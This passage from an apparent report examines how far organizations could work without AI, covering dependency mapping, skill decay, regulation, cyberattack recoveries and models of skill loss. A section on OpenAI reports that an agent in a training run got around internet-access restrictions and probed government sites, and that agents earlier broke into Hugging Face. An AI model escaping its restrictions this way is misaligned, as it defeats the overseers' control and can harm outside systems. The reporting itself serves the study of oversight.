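A developer who created a 500-line file, added 400 of its lines and last changed it 100 days ago scores 4.35. If AI wrote all 400 lines, the score falls only to 2.96, still above the study's unadjusted median of 2.79. The developer keeps credit for creating the file and for changing it recently, even if that meant approving whatever the AI produced.

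Cury and Avelino also did not test whether anyone understood the code. They assumed that people learn less from code they copy. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that how much people learn may depend on how they use the AI, so two developers with identical logs could understand their files very differently. An employer would learn more by asking each supposed expert to explain a file and fix a fault in it without AI, then recalculating the truck factor with only those who succeed.

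### Records that AI writes

AI could improve an organization's records. It can interview people before they retire, describe procedures that nobody had time to write down, and do the tedious work of updating manuals. AccComp would have benefited from a complete list of what FAMSyst did.

But a manual written by an AI system may describe how the AI does the job, which could involve comparing thousands of documents at once. A person may need a different method. If the AI also updates the manual, it can look current even though no employee has read it for years.

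Records can also mislead people when they contain AI classifications that later pass for facts, which *AI Debris* calls "data debris." An adjuster who finds "high fraud risk" in a claims file, with no reason attached, can't tell whether to believe it. The paper's evidence for this problem is limited. One of its examples is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but the paper acknowledges that no public account shows how the tool affected recruiters afterwards.

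### Testing the records

Reading a manual is a poor way to judge it, because a reader who knows the job fills in the gaps without noticing. It is better to have people who didn't write the procedure carry it out from the records alone:

1. Choose a critical process and copy every record that staff would still have with the AI off.
2. Pick a few people who have the right general training but haven't done this job or written its procedure.
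3. Give them past cases, including a rare one such as a year-end adjustment, and don't tell them which steps to expect.
4. Have someone who knows the job watch and write down every question. If the participants get stuck, the observer can answer, but each answer counts as a gap in the records.
5. Compare the results with answers that a person has checked independently of the AI.

While FAMSyst was still running at AccComp, an accountant from another team could have prepared a client's tax forms from the asset list and the firm's own notes. The totals would not have matched FAMSyst's, and someone would have found the missing allocation before the tax agency did.

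The most important number is how many steps people left out without realizing it, because questions and slow work are at least visible at the time. Small gaps also add up quickly. A newcomer with a 98% chance of getting each step right has only a 45% chance of completing a 40-step procedure correctly.

An experienced employee should do the same cases as the newcomers, also without AI. If that person succeeds where the newcomers fail, the organization still has the knowledge but hasn't written it down, and should do so before that person leaves. If nobody succeeds, the organization already has to rebuild the knowledge. For a physical process like making Fogbank, the test has to include making the product, because the records may omit something that nobody ever knew.

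People can't take this test twice on the same procedure, because after the first attempt they know part of the job. A small organization may run out of newcomers within a few years, but by then it will have several more people who have done the work at least once without AI.

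## How deeply AI is built into an organization's work

Testing staff and records shows whether people could do a particular job without AI. Managers also need to know which jobs people would have to take over if a given AI system were switched off, and what else would stop in the meantime. Both depend on how deeply the organization has built AI into its work.

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how deeply it is built in. The insurer that left 80% of its claims to AI but kept its adjusters practiced at handling claims could still withdraw the AI. A water utility might use AI only to set chemical doses, a tiny part of its work, but if it has removed the panel that let staff set them by hand, losing the AI might force it to stop supplying water.

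### Mapping the dependencies

An organization can map its dependence on AI in five steps:

1. List the critical processes and note how long each can stop before it causes serious harm.
2. For each process, record every AI system it uses and the model behind that system, including AI inside suppliers' products.
3. Mark whether staff have a route without AI, when they last used it on real cases, and how many cases they handled.
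4. Record which other processes it needs information or goods from.
5. Remove one AI system from the map and trace what stops. A process stops if it uses that system and has no working route without it, or if it needs something from a process that has stopped. Continue until nothing else stops, then put the system back and remove the next one.

AI inside suppliers' products is probably the easiest to miss. Cognizant's *AI Foundation platforms and models in banking* describes how software suppliers built models they chose themselves into platforms that banks already relied on, and claims that nobody at a bank has ever fully mapped where these models are. Cognizant sells help with this problem and gives no evidence for the claim. Still, a bank can't easily see which model a supplier uses, so it may need a contract that requires the supplier to disclose the model and any later change.

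Access can also depend on AI. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann lists what a company may have to restore after a failure, including models, prompts and settings, the data that AI systems search for answers, and the accounts and access keys that agents use. The accounts matter for manual work too. If only the purchasing agent has a login for a supplier's website, the human buyers can't place an order there, even if they know how to do the job.

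An organization's procedure for working without AI may also fail in practice. *AI Debris* distinguishes staff who have lost the ability to do a job from "procedural debris", a workflow that still relies on the AI's output after the AI is gone. Suppose an insurer sends every claim with an AI fraud score above 70 to a senior adjuster. With the AI off, claims have no score, and even excellent adjusters won't know which ones to pass on. The paper suggests comparing written procedures from before and after the AI arrived. This comparison is part of a longer checklist for withdrawing AI, which the paper doesn't test on a real organization, but it takes little effort and could reveal that the workflow depends on the score.

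### An example with six processes

An imaginary company delivers medical supplies to hospitals. It has six critical processes and uses two AI models, A and B.

| Process | AI model | Needs something from | Route without AI, and last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | A | No other process | Staff type in orders; three weeks ago |
| Allocating stock | A, inside the warehouse software | Taking orders | None |
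| Packing | None | Allocating stock | People already do it |
| Planning deliveries | B | Packing | Dispatchers plan routes; last month |
| Invoicing | A | Planning deliveries | Written procedure; four years ago |
| Buying stock | A | Allocating stock | Buyers phone manufacturers; last month |

The company counts a route as working only if staff have used it in the past year. That limit is somewhat arbitrary, but four years is long enough to doubt the invoicing procedure. Allocating stock and invoicing therefore have no working alternative:

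share with no working alternative = 2 ÷ 6 = 33%

If the company removes model A, staff can still take orders by hand, but stock allocation stops. The packers then don't know which boxes to fill, and the buyers don't know what is running low. With nothing packed, there are no deliveries to plan and nothing to invoice. Only two of the six processes lack a working alternative, but five stop, including packing, which uses no AI.

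The longest chain of dependent failures is the longest run of stopped processes in which each needs something from the one before. Here the chain has four processes: allocating stock, packing, planning deliveries and invoicing. Processes that depend on each other in a circle should each count only once. If the company removes model B instead, the dispatchers take over and nothing stops.

Suppose AI does half of all the company's tasks, and four-fifths of those tasks are taking orders. If the company gave order-taking back to people, the AI share would fall from 50% to 10%, but removing model A would still stop the same five processes.

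The map also helps the company decide what to fix. A working manual route for either invoicing or stock allocation would cut the share of processes with no alternative from 33% to 17%. But if the company adds one only for invoicing, removing model A would still stop five processes, including invoicing, which would have no deliveries to bill. If it adds one only for stock allocation, removing model A would stop only invoicing.

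If the company hadn't known that the warehouse software uses model A, its map would have wrongly shown that removing A stopped only invoicing. Turning model A off for a planned hour would be a good way to check the map, since real outages tend to expose dependencies that nobody wrote down.

How soon each process would stop may matter more than how many processes are in the chain. If the warehouse has half a day's allocated orders, the packers can keep going for that long. Invoicing could perhaps wait two weeks. The company should therefore write the expected stopping time next to each process and compare it with the time staff need to take over.

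### What makes the dependence deeper

It is harder to map where an organization uses AI when agents pass work to other agents. In their research review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) note that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can spread and are hard to trace. Agents may also choose which other agents to call as they work, in which case a map made in January could be wrong by March. An organization can keep its map current by logging these handoffs.

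A person who takes over partway through such a chain also inherits half-finished work. An AI purchasing agent may have asked a second agent to negotiate a price and a third to book a truck. The human buyer then has to find out what the agents promised, and to whom. It would help if each agent left a short note in plain language at every handoff, where staff could read it without AI.

Data formats can create a similar problem. Many AI systems store documents as embeddings, long lists of numbers that people can't read but that let a computer find texts with similar meanings. This does no harm as long as the company keeps the original documents and an ordinary way to search them. But if it lets its old filing system lapse, staff may have the documents and no practical way to find the right one.

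Interfaces often disappear for sensible reasons. If nobody has used an order screen for two years, the IT department will want to stop paying for it. A supplier may close its phone line because nearly all its customers now send orders through agents. Each decision saves money but may remove the last way for people to place orders themselves.

A manual route can become inadequate as the volume of work grows. Suppose the medical supplier's dispatchers can plan 40 delivery runs a day by hand. When the company made 40 runs a day, they could replace the AI completely. If it now makes 400, they can replace only a tenth of the AI's work, even though they are as skilled as ever and used the manual route last month. The map should therefore record how much of the current work each route could handle.

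In that case, staff who worked there before the AI can't return to their old methods, because people never handled 400 routes. The company would have to hire and train a much larger team, or decide in advance which 40 routes matter most.

### What the AI companies' own figures show

AI companies publish some of the most detailed figures on how much of an organization's work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, based on the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

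The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 80% was the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that went into use without human edits, and no outsider has verified its figure.

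Disagreement over what to count goes back further. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure left out.

Even an exact measure of the share of code Claude writes wouldn't show whether Anthropic could manage without it. Software that Claude wrote keeps running when Claude is off, but engineers would need to understand it well enough to change or repair it, which the share doesn't measure. One employee wrote that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself", but one person's account doesn't test whether engineers could work without Claude.

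The share of code Claude writes doesn't include other work that depends on it. At Anthropic, Claude now also reviews proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Without Claude, the company would lose both its main source of new code and one of its checks on that code, while human review is already a bottleneck.

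The filing's figures on code volume allow a rough estimate of how much of the work people could take over. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so engineers who went back to their 2024 pace would each produce about 2% of their current volume. But Infobae also reports that the company grew from 940 employees to 5,300 over roughly that period. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, they could together write more than five times as much code by hand as the company produced in 2024.

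Both calculations assume that engineers have kept their old skills. They also treat a line of code as a unit of useful work, which it isn't. In the second quarter of 2026, when the increase was only eightfold, Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Manual capacity depends on how much of the new code the company needs for its essential work, which these figures don't measure.

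Anthropic also publishes an index of its AI research and development. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

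By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work on this scale, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index is more informative than the code share because it describes the human role. But it would rate any task Claude led as AL4, whether a researcher could easily do the task alone or nobody at the company could.

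Hours of work are also hard to interpret. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each human hour. Even that figure doesn't give the number of people needed to replace the agents, because an agent may get more done in an hour than a person would.

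An outside estimate suggests a much smaller loss than the code figures do. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports on a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research. If so, without Claude, progress would continue at about 60% of its current pace, as long as the staff could still work as they used to.

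That is a rough guess. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the earlier period already included some use of AI, so 60% may be too high. METR also said that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, which fits the absence of any AL5 work in the index.

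*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and the effects of automation on oversight. For judging whether people could still work without AI, a more useful disclosure would be when engineers last fixed a serious fault without Claude and how long it took.

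### What existing rules require

Financial regulators already require some of this mapping. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to document which functions depend on computer systems and outside suppliers, and to keep a register of their technology contracts. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business.

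British rules require banks and insurers to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption they could allow before it caused customers intolerable harm. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must never go more than two days without access to payments. It then has to map the people, processes, technology, premises and information the service depends on.

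The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, also expects them to plan for a "stressed exit" from important outsourcing contracts. This means leaving a supplier in a crisis, such as the supplier's insolvency, when it may be unable to help with the move.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, ignore or override their output, and stop them safely. It does not require that anyone be able to carry on the work once a system has been stopped.

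| Rule | A test or only a plan? | Would another AI supplier satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA exit plans | A plan that the firm must test sufficiently | Yes; bringing the service in-house would too |
| UK impact tolerances | A test against severe but plausible disruptions | Yes, if the firm can switch within the tolerance |
| UK stressed exit | A plan that the supervisor expects the firm to test | Yes |
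| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Neither, as far as work without AI is concerned | The question doesn't arise; a replacement high-risk system would need the same controls |

A bank could therefore comply with all of these rules and still have no capacity to do the work manually. That is reasonable if the danger is a supplier's bankruptcy, because a second AI supplier would solve the problem, but less so if the bank has to withdraw AI because of a fault that many models share. A second supplier may not help even in an ordinary outage. ITPro reports overlapping disruptions of two to three hours at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

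*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are examining how banks use AI agents and how well the banks can recover from serious disruption. Some US banks are making backup plans to keep operations running if they have to shut an agent down, according to one unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. The source didn't say whether people or other software would take over the agent's work.

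The British approach would need only a small change to cover manual work. A bank could add a scenario in which no AI model is available from any supplier, and have its staff process real or realistic payments throughout the test. If the tolerance is two days and staff need three days to process the most urgent payments, the bank has failed, even if it has a good contract with a second supplier.

Few organizations are likely to publish such a result voluntarily. *AI Debris* says the same of its own checklist, because a company that honestly documents its failures takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid. The paper suggests that regulators or large customers make the checklist a condition of a license or contract, with some protection for those who report problems in good faith.

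## What happened when organizations went back to manual work

Organizations rarely publish tests of how well they could work without their technology, but cyberattacks have forced several large ones to work that way publicly. The attacks cut off computer systems generally, so staff lost email and records that they would still have if only AI were gone.

### Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, discovered ransomware on its network on March 19, 2019. Ransomware encrypts files, and the attackers demand payment to unlock them. Hydro refused to pay. It isolated its plants from each other and told their staff to work manually as far as they could.

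The results varied widely within Hydro. According to the company's public updates, its smelters kept producing at close to normal levels with more manual work. The division that makes custom aluminium profiles for products like window frames and car parts ran at about half its normal output in the first days and 70% to 80% after a week. One unit of that division, which supplies building facade systems, was still almost at a standstill.

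Staff who had never run the plants on paper got help from older colleagues who had, and news reports described retired workers coming back. The plants mainly lacked information. Operators can shape aluminium on a press without a network, but they need to know what the customer ordered. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $35 to $40 million), mostly from lost sales in the profiles division. The accounts took longer to recover than most of the factories, and Hydro had to postpone its quarterly results by about five weeks.

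### The Irish health service

On May 14, 2021, ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health system. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. It commissioned and published an independent review of the response by the accounting firm PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

Doctors and nurses worked on paper after losing access to patient records, scans, laboratory systems, email and many of their phones. Hospitals kept treating emergencies and postponed much of the rest, and the HSE's chief executive said appointments in some areas had fallen by 80%. Nobody has published a figure for the share of all care that continued.

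Some treatments could not be done manually, however skilled and well rested the staff were. Modern radiotherapy machines need digital treatment plans, so public cancer centres had to interrupt treatment when the software was unavailable, and some patients moved to private hospitals.

The attackers released the decryption key after six days, apparently without payment. Even so, the HSE needed until September 21, more than four months after the attack, to decrypt all its servers and restore 99% of its applications. PwC found that the HSE had no tested plan for losing its computers nationwide, and that staff spent time during the crisis working out which systems mattered most. They would have known this in advance if they'd had the dependency map described in the previous section.

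The postponed appointments also added to the work afterwards. If a clinic handles 20% of its normal appointments for four weeks, it falls 3.2 weeks behind. If it then works at 110% of its normal pace, it needs another 32 weeks to catch up. A measure of manual capacity that covers only the outage would miss those 32 weeks.

### Asahi

Asahi, the Japanese drinks company, lost its domestic ordering and shipping systems to ransomware on September 29, 2025. Production also stopped, but the company's six Japanese breweries began brewing again within days. Employees took orders by phone and fax and wrote them down by hand.

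The company's own estimates for October put beer division sales at more than 90% of the previous year's level, food at more than 70% and soft drinks at about 60%. The lost work is easier to compare in days:

lost days of work = (1 − share of normal work kept) × days of disruption

For October, that comes to at most three days of sales for beer, nine for food and about 12 for soft drinks. Last October's sales are an imperfect baseline, because demand may have changed for other reasons. The choice of products may also have narrowed without showing up in the sales figures, since a brewer can concentrate on its bestsellers when every order takes longer to process.

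Electronic ordering started to return in early December, and Asahi expected its logistics to be back to normal by February 2026. Like Hydro, it also had to delay its financial results. Staff kept most of the beer shipping for about two months, but they did a reduced version of the job while the company rebuilt its systems.

### What happened to hospital patients

Attacks on factories do mostly financial harm, whereas attacks on hospitals let researchers study injury and death. The researchers' results differ, partly because the attacks were different.

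The WannaCry cyberattack disrupted English hospitals for about a week in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared hospital activity that week with activity in ordinary weeks. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but deaths did not rise. The researchers noted that mortality is a crude measure of harm, because deaths that week wouldn't reflect the harm from a cancer diagnosis delayed by a month.

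An American working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), did find more deaths. It studied attacks between 2016 and 2021 using records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Attacked hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week and recovered within about three weeks.

McGlave and colleagues looked at patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. Ambulances take some patients elsewhere during an attack, so those who still arrive may be sicker or healthier than usual, which would make it misleading to compare the death rates of everyone treated before and during it. About three in 100 patients who were already there would normally die in the hospital, compared with about four in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated that attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the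 period.

Their method accounts well for changes in which patients arrive, but it can't identify which missing system caused the harm. Staff may have been slow because they lacked records, drug warnings or practice working on paper, and these causes would not all matter equally to a hospital that lost only its AI.

Hospitals nearby can suffer as well. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined two San Diego emergency departments whose own computers were working normally while a neighboring hospital group was under attack. They compared the weeks before, during and after it:

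| Measure at the two neighboring departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

This is a before-and-after comparison at one pair of sites, so something else could explain part of the increase. But the pattern is what one would expect if ambulances were avoiding the attacked hospitals.

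The attacked hospitals could keep working manually partly because neighboring hospitals took the patients they couldn't treat. If every hospital in a city used the same AI model and had to stop using it on the same day, they would all need help at once. None of these studies covers that situation. The closest case is the Irish attack, which hit a whole national system.

### Losing only the AI

In spring 2023, programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT but kept their computers, code and colleagues. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on March 31 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until April 28. Researchers could compare these programmers with those in neighboring countries, who still had ChatGPT.

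Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban twice and got noticeably different results. In their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they used hourly activity from more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block also increased, so some of the recovery may have come from people who regained access to ChatGPT.

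The second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data from more than 36,000 users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to faulty answers they couldn't recognize, while experienced programmers knew which small jobs they could safely hand over.

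We can't learn much about skill decay from either paper. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so people had hardly had time to forget how to program. Public GitHub activity also leaves out a lot of what programmers do at work. A ban now would affect people who have relied on far better systems for years, and some who have never worked without them, so its effect could be much larger than in 2023.

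*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined American share trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell, and it fell most for companies that had just released news. Some investors seem to have postponed reading the news, or traded less on it, even though they could have read it themselves. Waiting is often sensible when an outage will probably end in an hour or two, so a drop in output during a short outage is a poor measure of what people could do without AI if they had to.

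Evidence from the AI outages of 2025 and 2026 is limited. AI companies' status pages record when a service failed and when it came back, but not what customers' staff did in the meantime. An employer could fill this gap with little effort by noting, after each outage, which tasks stopped, which ones people did themselves, and which ones they left for later.

### Companies that brought people back

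Two well-known reversals in 2025 involved customer service. One was at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July that it would cut 45 jobs because an AI voice bot was reducing calls. The bank put the reduction at about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized, and admitted it had been wrong to think it didn't need the roles.

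The bank could reverse its decision easily because only weeks had passed. The staff still knew the job, and the bank offered them the choice of keeping it. Two years later, it would have had to find and train 45 new people. The bank also kept the voice bot, so the case shows a company correcting its forecast of how many people it needed, not working without AI.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting remote workers, starting with a very small pilot, so that customers could always reach a human.

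Klarna restored a route to a person for customers who wanted one. The AI assistant's share of the work did not shrink, although many reports treated the change as a retreat from AI. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Restoring the route helps with manual capacity because expanding a working route is easier than rebuilding a lost one, but a small team that handles difficult complaints couldn't take over the other chats at short notice.

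The accounting firm AccComp is a better example than either of these companies of choosing to return to manual work, because it withdrew its fixed-asset software and had people do the job again.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI withdrew AI from part of its own work in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access on September 20. The company decided to stop that run and then pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, and tool use includes executing code or searching files. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't do much of an engineer's work.

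OpenAI paused training hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but didn't announce this until October 23. The pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal use of the models restarted the same day, which suggests that employees had also been without them.

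OpenAI, which says AI already does some of its research, thus gave up its best models for about a week. These accounts don't show which tasks employees took over, which they gave to less capable models, which they postponed, or how much research continued. Without those details, we can't judge how well the company could work manually. Staff may have gone back to writing code by hand, or they may have used an older model and hardly noticed the difference.

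According to the accounts, AI agents did at least some of the testing of the repairs. OpenAI had made further security testing a condition of ending the pause. The Straits Times describes teams of AI agents trying to break out of their restricted environments, where they found previously unknown flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company used a vast amount of computing power for such tests after an earlier incident in July, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service they examined. The reports don't identify the models behind these agents, so it is unclear how the testing fitted with a pause on tool use.

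This makes the pause a weak example of a return to manual work, since the company relied on AI for some of the work needed to switch its AI back on. There may have been no good alternative, because people might have taken months to find the same flaws, and it would be odd to refuse a better test because a machine ran it. But if the staff couldn't have judged the repairs without AI, the length of the pause depended on AI too. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models.

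People had to stop the original run because it didn't stop automatically as it should have. That failure caused confusion about whether anyone ought to stop it. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In the terms used for nuclear plants, a person saw the cue, but diagnosis took most of the time. A drill in which staff had to decide whether to stop a run might have shortened the diagnosis.

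OpenAI had already paused some uses of its models after the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI accepting slower research and putting its effort into repairs, rather than having people do the models' work. Training a new model can usually wait a week without hurting anyone. A hospital or a payments company has far less time before harm begins, so OpenAI's willingness to pause is weak evidence of whether they could do the same.

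OpenAI also gave the models fewer permissions when it brought them back. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. Partial withdrawal is less disruptive than full withdrawal, and most organizations might choose it. However, METR and Redwood Research, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, said they had not verified the company's fixes.

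OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again. It could list beforehand the tasks its models perform with tools, then record whether a person, another model or nobody did each task during the pause.

### Why some did better than others

The table shows what share of the work people kept up in each case and what they lacked. "Unknown" means no published account gives a figure.

| Case | What people lost | Share of normal work kept | Time until normal or nearly normal | What was missing |
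|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, profiles | Computers | About 50% at first, 70–80% after a week | Weeks | Order information |
| Irish health service | Computers | Unknown; 20% of appointments in the worst areas | Four months | Records, scans, a list of priorities |
| Asahi, October | Ordering and shipping systems | Over 90% for beer, about 60% for soft drinks | About four months, as forecast | Electronic orders |
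| Italian programmers | ChatGPT | About half for two days in one study, mixed effects in another | Days | Help with routine tasks |
| OpenAI | Tool use by its best models | Unknown | 6 to 11 days | Unknown |

The Commonwealth Bank and Klarna don't appear because neither stopped using its AI.

Simple, repetitive work seems to survive best. Hydro's smelters make large amounts of a few products, while its profiles division depends on thousands of individual orders. Comparing the two is more informative than comparing separate companies, because they had the same management and faced the same attack. However, the ransomware may have reached more machines in the profiles division, and smelters have strong reasons to keep running regardless, since the metal can solidify in the equipment if they stop. Asahi's beer and soft drinks might differ for similar reasons, but the company hasn't published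 enough detail to tell.

Older staff at Hydro remembered how to work on paper, which probably helped. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody compared plants that had such people with plants that didn't. That comparison would be worth making, because this is the advantage most likely to disappear. Ukraine's power companies had crews who were used to switching equipment by hand, and such crews may also be less common in ten years.

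There is little evidence about whether drills help. The Irish health service had no tested plan and still kept emergency care going, which shows that people can improvise a great deal when they know their jobs. But some of the delay came from deciding which systems to restore first and finding ways to contact people, and a drill would have exposed both problems. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare several hospitals hit by the same attack, only some of which had practiced working on paper beforehand.

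None of these attacks shows how an organization would handle a permanent loss of its computers. The longest of these disruptions lasted about four months, and the staff knew throughout that their computers were coming back, so they had no reason to hire permanent staff to replace them or redesign the work. An organization that withdrew its AI for good would have to do both.

The cyberattack cases probably make going back to manual work after relying on AI look easier than it would be. Without computers, Irish doctors could still diagnose patients and Hydro's operators could still run presses, because they did that work every day. Their employers had automated records and messages but left most of the skilled work to people. An insurer whose AI had settled claims for five years would still have its files and phones, which the Irish hospitals badly missed, but it might not have anyone who had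 settled a claim recently.

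## Mathematical models of adopting AI and going back

Nobody has documented a large organization that ran on AI for years and then gave it up for good. Researchers have built mathematical models of people who lose skill while using AI, to study when those people would go back to working without it. The models can't forecast what a real organization will do, because the researchers chose most of the numbers themselves. They are more useful for deciding what an organization should measure.

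### People who copy whoever earns more

In Lambiotte's model, from November 2026, a large number of people do the same job, each either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns their own skill s, which runs from 0 (can't do the job) to 1 (expert). Someone using AI earns

b − c × x

Here b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is the strength of crowding, meaning how much value AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar results. In this model, an AI user's skill does not affect their earnings.

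Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use:

- working alone: rate of change of s = g × (1 − s)
- using AI: rate of change of s = −f × s

The relearning speed is g and the fading speed is f. Lambiotte mostly sets them equal.

Every so often, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

1/2 + (β/2) × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

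where β is how strongly earnings influence the choice. People don't ask whether they have the colleague's skill, so an AI user who copies an expert may find that they can no longer do the work.

Much of the model's behavior depends on the ratio ρ = g/k, where k is the rate at which people would switch if earnings made no difference. When ρ is low, people switch back and forth before their skills have changed much, but when it is high, they stay with one way of working long enough for their skills to adjust to it.

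### Why going back is harder than starting

Leave out crowding for now, and let h be the average skill of the people working alone. The share of AI users then changes at the rate

2kβ × x × (1 − x) × (b − h)

so AI use spreads whenever b is greater than h. In a population of experts h is 1, and they take up AI only if b exceeds 1.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, and one person goes back to working alone. After a time t this holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−gt), but the holdout may give up at any point. If imitation is weak, holdouts give up at the rate k whatever they earn, so the chance that one is still working alone after time t is e^(−kt). Averaging the skill over the time that holdouts last gives

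average skill = g ÷ (g + k) = ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)

A holdout wins over more than one colleague before giving up only if this average exceeds b, so the population returns to manual work only when b falls below ρ/(1 + ρ).

For ρ = 0.4, that threshold is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29. That value of ρ would apply if people reconsidered their choice about once a week, so that holdouts lasted two weeks on average, and skills took about five weeks to adapt. When earnings influence people more strongly (β = 0.8), the threshold is 0.32 in Lambiotte's full calculation, because the least skilled holdouts give up first and those who remain are more skilled on average. He also simulated 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. Their chance of leading the population back from AI disappeared between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34, as the calculation predicts.

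When b is between 0.32 and 1, people keep doing whatever they are already doing, an effect called hysteresis. If b is 0.6, for example, experts never adopt AI, but people who have lost their skill keep using it, even though they would all eventually earn 1 instead of 0.6 by going back. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1, so there would be no trap.

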